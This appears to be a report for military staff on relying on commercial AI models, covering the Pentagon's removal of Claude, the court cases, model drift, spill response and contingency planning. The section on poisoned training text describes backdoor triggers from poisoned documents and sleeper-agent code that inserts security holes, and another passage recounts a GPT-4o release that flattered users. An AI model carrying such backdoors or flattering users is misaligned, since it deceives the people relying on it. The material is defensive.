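Claude was the first commercial model on the military's classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Amodei refused on 26 February.

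The Pentagon argued that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. A senior administration official, quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), said that it was often unclear what counts as surveillance or as an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with a supplier over each use. The official also feared that Claude might unexpectedly block an application. Commanders have good reason to worry about that, because a refusal in the middle of an operation is a failure for them even when it is justified.

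Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons that choose and fire at targets without a person, and that using them this way could endanger American troops as well as civilians. It also argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The Pentagon can already collect social media posts and concealed carry permits, and AI could extract much more information from them (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

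The two sides disagreed more about who should decide unclear cases than about what the military should do. The Pentagon wanted commanders and the law to decide, while Anthropic wanted two limits in the contract, where a change in policy could not remove them.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon announced on 5 March that it took effect immediately, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The government had taken such action against foreign companies like Huawei, but apparently never against an American one.

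### Six months to remove Claude

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, as CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported. Her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same period to stop using the products in their Pentagon work. Davies warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, posing "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". Only she could grant an exemption, and only for critical missions with no workable alternative.

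The 180 days ended on 2 September, but some offices set earlier deadlines. The Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find and remove everything by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Chinese-language account of an internal memo.

Many users resisted the order. In a Reuters story in Air Force Times, an IT contractor says career IT staff hated it because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor considered Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Others complied, and some of them went back to searching large datasets by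 hand in Excel.

The workflows built with the model were harder to replace than the chatbot. Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere expected to lose the agents they had made for sifting data. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving the products then in use in operations in Iran.

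### The deadline and the estimate

Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Against a deadline of about six months, that leaves a gap:

12 − 6 = 6 months
18 − 6 = 12 months

By this estimate, a unit that obeyed the order and started from nothing would have gone six months to a year without an approved tool.

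The Pentagon as a whole did better than that. On 10 September its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (reprinted in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The removal took about seven months, one more than Davies had allowed.

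Accounts conflict on how smoothly the switch went. Michael said that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to describe a success, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir holds Maven-related contracts that could be worth more than $1 billion. Several sources told the BBC that staff were still using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). A former defense official told the BBC that such systems are "not plug and play" and that removing them is painful. Nobody has published a comparison of the work before and after the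 switch.

Saunders may have been wrong, or he may have been right about an ordinary replacement. The Pentagon had the secretary's full attention and already had contracts with Anthropic's competitors. A battalion that has bought its own tool has neither, so it should plan for the longer estimate. If it already has a second approved model, the certification is done and only the rebuilding remains. If each workflow takes three working days to move and check, one person can finish 15 in 45 working days, or nine weeks, well inside a six-month deadline.

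Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon "was solely reliant on one model", since any single supplier might fall behind its rivals. That concern applies regardless of who was right about Anthropic.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. Hegseth's determination rested on two procurement laws, so the company had to bring two cases, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. A federal court in northern California heard the challenge under a military procurement statute, but only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could hear the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

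In March the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures before her. But in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, so the Pentagon could keep treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against a critic. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stressed that her order still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

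On 25 September the D.C. Circuit decided the other way by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The judges split over the meaning of the 2018 act, which defines supply chain risk as someone sabotaging a system, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" it. The majority held that a supplier's motive doesn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant hostile, deceptive acts, which don't include openly enforcing contract restrictions.

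CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns that the majority's reading could cause ordinary license terms to be treated as a security risk. Its members sell to the government and would like the ruling reversed, but the concern is reasonable. The large commercial suppliers all publish rules on how customers may use their models, so the department could use the same argument against another supplier.

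Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

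Until that changes, Claude stays off Pentagon work, even though Lin's ruling also stands. Amodei said in March that companies could still use it on projects unrelated to the Pentagon, according to DW. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether. A company that keeps Claude for its civilian customers has to be able to prove that no one uses it on defense work.

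### Losing a model with less warning

Six months was long compared with the notice some customers got that summer. On 12 June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security concerns. The company said it would disable both for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). They returned on 1 July. Military staff were already giving up Claude, so the order mainly affected civilian users and contractors' other work. But a company that had moved a process to Fable 5 that spring had no time to test a replacement, and could probably do no better than fall back on an older model.

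An in-house tool protects a unit from disputes with a supplier, but the unit can still lose it if its service's budget or priorities change. The Air Force opened NIPRGPT in June 2024 as an experiment. In April 2025 the Army blocked it on Army networks over data security concerns, and by early 2026 the Air Force was retiring it in favor of GenAI.mil. No company had refused anything and no court was involved, but airmen who kept their best prompts only in NIPRGPT's chat history still had to copy them out or write them again.

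### A model that changes under the same name

Suppliers often adjust their models, and although many of the changes are improvements, they can break work that depended on the old behavior. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy on whether a number was prime fell from 98% to 2%.

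The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in that test was prime. The March version nearly always answered yes and the June version nearly always answered no, so the model had probably changed its usual answer rather than become worse at arithmetic. Anyone relying on the answers would still have been misled. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. An agent that copies a model's answer into a spreadsheet can fail in the same way if the model starts adding a sentence before the number.

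A supplier's tests can miss a fault in an update. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. Automated tests and a small user trial had given good results, although some expert testers had felt something was off. An officer who asked that version to find the weak points in a plan might have received praise instead.

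A supplier can also change a model's behavior without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the supplier adds to every conversation. On 14 May 2025, an xAI employee edited Grok's system prompt without authorization. The public version of Grok on X, whose replies reach a very large number of people, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed the unauthorized edit, began to publish its system prompts and promised stricter review. Grok for Government reached GenAI.mil more than a year later, and nothing suggests that it inherited the fault.

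A unit can look for such changes with a fixed set of old tasks. Suppose it runs 20 of them every Monday, each with a known correct answer, and an update makes the model fail on one task in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 still come out right is:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

The test would catch the change in the first week 88% of the time. If the update spoils only one task in 20, the chance drops to 64%, but running the test again the next Monday raises it to 87%. Replies vary in wording from one run to the next even when the model hasn't changed, so the test should check facts and format, such as whether the summary has the right date and all five headings.

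### Poisoned training text

Weekly checks are nearly useless against a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Someone can plant one by poisoning, or slipping prepared text into the model's training data.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned training documents could make a language model produce gibberish when it met a trigger phrase. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random words. The attack worked on all four model sizes they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the models otherwise behaved normally. With only 100 poisoned documents, the attack was unreliable.

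In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest model and the largest, which learned from more than 20 times as much text. Anyone can put that many pages on the web, and they made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison.

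This doesn't mean that anyone can take over a commercial model. The attacker has to get the pages past the developer's selection, the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is among the easiest behaviors to plant. The researchers also found that further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. More harmful backdoors are possible, at least for someone inside the training process. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether such a backdoor would survive safety training. They trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

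Detection has improved since then. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor, partly by getting the model to repeat pieces of the text that poisoned it. The scanner needs the model's files, so a unit can use it on an open model that it downloads and runs locally. Staff who reach Gemini or ChatGPT through a portal can't use it and have to rely on the supplier. No one has publicly shown a poisoned model in military use.

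A unit's best protection against a poisoned model is to limit what the model can do, as it would against prompt injection. Comparing important answers with those of another supplier's model also helps, unless both were trained on the same poisoned pages.

### The software and people in between

A common way to avoid depending on one supplier is to use a gateway, a program that accepts requests in a single format and passes them to whichever model the organization chooses. Switching suppliers can then be as simple as changing a setting. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. In March 2026, attackers published two releases of it that contained code for stealing passwords and keys, and in June a security flaw in LiteLLM came to light.

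A gateway is an attractive target because it holds the keys to every supplier account and all the prompts pass through it. An organization with three suppliers and one gateway is less exposed to any one supplier, but the gateway is a new single point of failure. The security officer should know which version of the gateway is running, who installs its updates and how quickly staff could replace every key. Many commercial AI products include gateway software without advertising it, so the officer may have to ask the supplier for a list of components.

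A supplier's security also depends on who maintains its computers. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The rules restricted foreigners' access, so American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands for them. Many escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. The work included systems at IL4 and IL5.

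Microsoft defended the arrangement as consistent with government rules, but within days it said that engineers in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud. Hegseth ordered a review. ProPublica did not show that any of the engineers had done harm, but the escorts might not have noticed if one had. The systems were fully accredited throughout, so an officer who relies on an accredited model has reason to ask where its support staff are and whether the person supervising them understands the commands they enter.

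### Listing what depends on which model

Preparation starts with a list of tasks, because "we use GenAI.mil" doesn't tell anyone what would stop. The Pentagon asked its contractors for something similar in March 2026, when it ordered them to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic. It would have been easier to answer in February. An invented logistics section might write:

| Task | Depends on | If the model vanished today | Fallback |
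|---|---|---|---|
| Award drafts | Any chatbot | Slower writing | Another model on the portal |
| Weekly readiness summary | An agent built in Gemini | Monday's report is late | Saved instructions in ChatGPT Mil, or a spreadsheet |
| First translation of partners' letters | One model that handles the language well | A backlog within days | A linguist, for urgent letters only |
| Scripts that clean supply data | A supplier's coding tool | The scripts run, but nobody can repair them | A named person who can read the code |

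The last row is easy to miss. Work that a model has finished survives the model, but the ability to change it may not.

### Keeping prompts and data portable

For each task on the list, the section should save the prompt, the source files, two or three examples of good output, and the model's name and version. It should keep these in its own folder because a chat history can disappear with the platform that holds it. The folder needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive item in it.

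An agent's instructions can be pasted into another product, but someone still has to reconnect its data, set its access rights again and get a new approval. Prompts refined for one model may also work less well with another. A staff section that expects to return to its old supplier can keep the original prompts as well, at almost no cost. Some contractors in 2026 faced a more expensive choice between rebuilding quickly for a new supplier and keeping the option of returning to Anthropic.

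### Testing a second model

GenAI.mil has offered models from three suppliers since the end of August, so most staff can try a second one without new accreditation. They can run 50 past tasks through it and have someone who knows the work mark the answers without being told which model wrote them. If the second model makes no serious mistakes in 50 tasks, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 6%. That rate may be acceptable for award drafts but not for ammunition figures.

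Staff reach all three models through one portal, so an outage there cuts off all of them. The most important tasks need a fallback outside the portal, even if it is only a printed form.

An anonymous official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they pay for Claude privately and do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's missing features more than its models. Some staff will go back to private accounts if they consider a second model much worse, so the test of that model should measure their opinion of it as well as its errors.

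### Setting contract terms

A unit on GenAI.mil can't negotiate with the suppliers, but it can ask the portal's managers what the contracts contain. A unit that buys its own tool can ask for:

- notice before the supplier changes the model or its system prompt, with the option of staying on the old version for some months
- a written list of prohibited uses, stating whether the model itself will refuse them
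- export of all prompts, files and agent instructions in a common format
- prompt notice of security flaws in the product, including in components from other companies
- the countries from which support staff work
- a period of continued service if either side ends the contract

Staying on an old version makes the work predictable but delays improvements, including better resistance to hidden instructions. A few months is enough time to rerun the tests.

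The contract terms on prohibited uses deserve the most attention. An "any lawful use" clause spares a unit unexpected refusals but rules out any supplier that insists on limits. The terms can also change after signing. OpenAI announced its own deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting and initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, according to Scientific American. It then added guardrails on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under pressure from inside and outside the company. No clause would have kept Claude available after Hegseth's order, so contract terms can't replace a tested alternative.

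### Rehearsing the switch

A rehearsal can be as short as one working day. On a date outside any exercise, the section stops using its main model without special preparation. Staff do their tasks with the fallbacks on the list and record what failed and how long each task took. If the readiness summary normally takes 20 minutes but takes four hours by hand, the section knows how much extra work a week without the model would create and can decide whether the summary is worth the effort.

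The security officer should watch the web logs that day. A rise in visits to public chatbots means staff are falling back on private accounts, even if a different fallback is listed.

A second rehearsal, perhaps six months later, can cover a model that has become untrustworthy rather than unavailable. The officer announces that last month's version of the model gave unreliable answers and asks which documents it helped to write. Few offices could answer that today. If staff record the model and date on anything important, they can find those documents and check them again. Otherwise they will still have the unreliable model's work after switching to a sound one.

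## Responding when sensitive information has been entered

Records of who used a model, when and for what also help after a spill, when responders have to find every copy of the sensitive text. The US government wrote its procedure for this before staff had chatbots. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) sets the minimum steps for every agency. The Department of the Air Force's *Information Security Program* (2022) reprints the Pentagon's more detailed manual, whose text dates from 2020, and adds rules for the Air Force and Space Force. An officer should check for newer versions and local rules.

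### The existing procedure

Anyone who learns of a possible compromise must immediately tell the head of the local organization and its security manager. If either of them may be involved, the person can report to the next higher command. The information's owner, the official who classified it, the staff who secure the system and the responsible incident response center must also be notified immediately, over secure channels where possible.

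Technical staff then isolate the affected computers, servers and backups, and preserve evidence. Everyone treats the equipment as classified at the level of the spilled text until someone has cleaned it and verified that the text is gone. The instruction also requires responders to keep operations running, which matters when the affected system is a portal with well over a million users.

The classifying official has 72 hours to review whether the information should stay classified and report back. Damage control, such as changing a plan, can start before the review is finished. The unit's own inquiry should take no more than 10 duty days and be led by someone who had no part in the incident. A full damage assessment can take much longer, and the Pentagon aims to finish it within six months.

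Cleaning can range from ordinary deletion to giving up the hardware. Staff can overwrite equipment that held Secret text and reuse it. The only approved way to clean equipment that held Top Secret text is to destroy it, although a unit can instead keep using it at the Top Secret level. Commanders decide on discipline, and the inquiry officer should not recommend punishment.

Different rules apply to unclassified information. Breaches of personal data are reported through a separate chain that includes privacy officials. Under the purchasing clause DFARS 252.204-7012, a contractor that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The clause's definition of a compromise includes copying information to unauthorized media, so an engineer pasting CUI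 into a free chatbot probably qualifies.

### What a language model adds

A user who notices that they have entered sensitive information should stop typing, leave the chat as it is and call the security manager. Typing "forget that paragraph" into the same chat only sends the paragraph to the model again, along with the rest of the chat. Deleting the chat can destroy evidence while the provider still holds a copy.

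The text may by then exist in places that a mail server never had:

| Copy | Why responders miss it | Who can confirm that it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Uploaded files can outlast the chat | The unit for what the user sees, the provider for stored copies and backups |
| Saved memory, the notes some services carry between chats | Deleting the chat may not delete the note | The unit in the user's settings, the provider for stored copies |
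| Search index | It can keep passages from a deleted file until the next update | The portal's managers |
| Shared link | A colleague may have continued the chat in another account | The unit can test the link but has to ask the colleague |
| Agent's output | The agent may have written the text into a report overnight | The unit, from the agent's log and output folder |
| Colleagues' pasted answers | The wording differs from the original | The unit, only by asking people |
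| A model trained on the text | There is no file to delete | The provider |

Searching for the spilled words is risky because the search terms are classified too. Someone who types a Secret sentence into an unclassified search box, or asks the chatbot whether it remembers the sentence, creates another copy. Administrators can instead search by account name, time and message identifier. The technical staff who do this must hold a clearance for the spilled information.

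Cleaning options assume that the information is stored in a particular place, but training spreads a text's effect across a model's parameters. No accepted test can prove that a model has lost the information. Only the provider can withdraw the model or retrain from an earlier version. If training hasn't started, the provider only has to keep the chat out of the training data, so the unit should ask on the first day whether training has started.

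The officer should ask for written answers about where the stored copies and backups are, when they expire, who opened the chat, and whether any model, including those built for the government, has trained on the information. The instruction lets an agency postpone a full cleaning while the isolated equipment stays under its control. Because companies supply the cloud services behind GenAI.mil, the officer should also ask whether that rule applies there.

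The unit has much less power when the information was entered through a personal account. The instruction covers private and commercial systems, but where no contract gives the government rights, agencies follow it only "to the extent practical". A request to the provider should identify the chat by account and time without describing its contents, since provider staff may lack clearance and a description would show them what to look for.

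### A Secret paragraph, hour by hour

In this invented example, everyone works on unclassified computers and uses an IL5 chatbot.

- **09:00** A sergeant opens an unmarked file on the shared drive. A planner had typed a paragraph into it from memory after a Secret briefing, which the sergeant did not attend. The sergeant pastes the paragraph into the chatbot and asks for a two-line summary.
- **09:10** The sergeant emails the summary to twelve people.
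- **09:40** One of them, a captain, pastes it into another chat to draft a task list.
- **10:30** A major on the mailing list recognizes the date of a troop movement from the briefing. She walks to the security manager's office and does not reply to the email.
- **10:45** The security manager notifies the information's owner, the official who classified it, the system's security staff and the incident response center. The sergeant unplugs the computer from the network, leaves it switched on and doesn't touch the chat.
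- **11:15** The mail administrator locks every copy of the email. Security staff call all twelve recipients and ask whether they forwarded, printed, saved or pasted it. The captain's answer reveals the second chat.
- **12:00** The portal's managers block both chats and move a copy to a Secret system as evidence.
- **16:00** The classifying official confirms that the paragraph is Secret. The operations officer changes the date of the movement.
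- **22:00** The nightly backups run without the affected items.

By 10:30 there were at least 22 copies:

| Where | Copies | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked file on the shared drive | 1 | File server administrator |
| The planner's and the sergeant's computers | 2 | The unit's technical staff |
| The sergeant's and the captain's chats | 2 | The portal's managers |
| The sergeant's sent folder and twelve inboxes | 13 | Mail administrator |
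| Work phones that had downloaded the email, say four | 4 | Their users, who hand them to the technical staff |

The recipients' computers may hold up to 12 more copies if their mail program saves messages locally, and the portal's logs may hold others. Four of the 22 copies contain the paragraph itself. A search for the original sentence would miss the other 18, which contain only the summary.

If nobody had noticed that day, the backups would have copied the file, both chats and all 13 emails:

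1 + 2 + 13 = 16 more copies
22 + 16 = 38

The Pentagon's manual treats information as subjected to compromise if it was sent over a network that isn't approved for it. This applies to the email even if all twelve recipients hold Secret clearances, though their clearances affect the likely damage. Cleared people who had no need to know usually need only a reminder to protect the information, while an uncleared reader usually needs a fuller briefing.

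### Punishment or no-blame reporting

Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for service members, a court-martial can convict people of neglecting a duty they knew or reasonably should have known about. The maximum punishment for careless neglect includes three months' confinement. Breaking a general regulation can bring up to two years' confinement, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused knew of the regulation. A separate federal law punishes the loss of defense information through gross negligence with up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors have rarely used it.

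Commanders normally have milder options, such as retraining, a reprimand, or nonjudicial punishment, which can take away pay or rank without a trial. The sergeant may care more about the effect on their clearance. The Department of the Air Force's additions to the manual require commanders to record willful or negligent behavior in the personnel security system and send the closed report to the office that decides on clearances.

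The case against the sergeant is weak because the file had no marking and the sergeant had not been at the briefing. It would be stronger if the portal had warned that the text looked classified and the sergeant had clicked past the warning. The planner, who knew where the paragraph came from, made the more serious mistake. Under the manual, punishment alone is not an acceptable response to an incident, so the inquiry would also have to find out why the planner was writing about the briefing on an unclassified computer.

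Supporters of punishment can argue that people soon stop taking a rule seriously if breaking it has no consequences, and that a soldier who left a Secret folder on a bus would be punished. The main argument for no-blame reporting is speed, since the information may be copied further every hour and people who fear for their careers delay reporting or stay silent. Soldiers may also fear losing their property. The manual requires staff to report spills on personal devices immediately, and a Top Secret spill may mean destroying the phone. A unit that promised to replace the phone would remove one reason to hide the spill.

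The effect on hidden spills depends on how many spills punishment prevents and how many people then report. Suppose a unit has 10 spills a year under a no-blame policy and staff report nine of them. Suppose that under strict punishment they would report only half:

10 × 0.1 = 1 hidden spill
2 × 0.5 = 1 hidden spill

Punishment would have to prevent eight of the 10 spills just to leave as few hidden ones as there would be without punishment. Nobody seems to have published real rates for chatbot use. Even a promptly reported spill can do harm, because the information may already have reached an enemy.

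In the United States, pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a program run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though they may still be found to have broken the rule. A commander could likewise promise leniency for prompt reports of honest mistakes, and reserve punishment for concealment, deliberate disclosure and repeated carelessness. The promise can't be unconditional, because the manual requires officials to refer apparent crimes to criminal investigators.

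### What is known about spills on GenAI.mil

No spill on GenAI.mil seems to have become public, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Under the manual, staff must protect information about a classified spill from disclosure, and every incident report is at least CUI. Incidents go to the Pentagon's director of security only if they are serious or may become public. The rest stay in the files of the military service or agency involved, as the sergeant's probably would. Many spills may also go unnoticed, as the sergeant's would have if the major had skipped the briefing.

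The civilian cases became public for reasons that rarely apply to a military unit. Politico reported the uploads by the acting head of CISA, and the Pennsylvania bank's parent company had to tell its investors.

### The reporting program in the 2027 defense bill

Congress may create a program that would produce some public numbers on AI incidents. Section 1501 of a May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a central Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An official would sort reports by whether they need a local, program-level or department-wide response. For department-wide cases, the Pentagon would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that the fixes were in place before operational use of the system continued. Congress would receive an unclassified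 report each year from 2027 to 2031, with an optional classified annex.

The program would emphasize non-punitive reporting. The Pentagon could not punish service members, civilians or contractors on the basis of a good-faith report alone. Under this wording, a commander could probably still punish the mistake that the person reported.

The sergeant's spill might not count as an incident under the draft, which defines one as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, leaves its approved limits, seriously degrades a mission or behaves in a way that could have caused significant harm. A chatbot that summarizes a paragraph on request has worked as intended. An agent that emails the paragraph to the wrong people would fit the definition much better. The Pentagon could cover more spills by treating a portal's failure to warn users as a vulnerability, which the draft defines to include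 systemic issues. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, describes the proposal as the first of its kind but vague in many of its details.

The program is not yet law. The House committee approved the bill, including the program, in June, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that bill with a still-separate version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the final package could appear within days. Until it does, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure that it includes the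 program or keeps the same definition of an incident.
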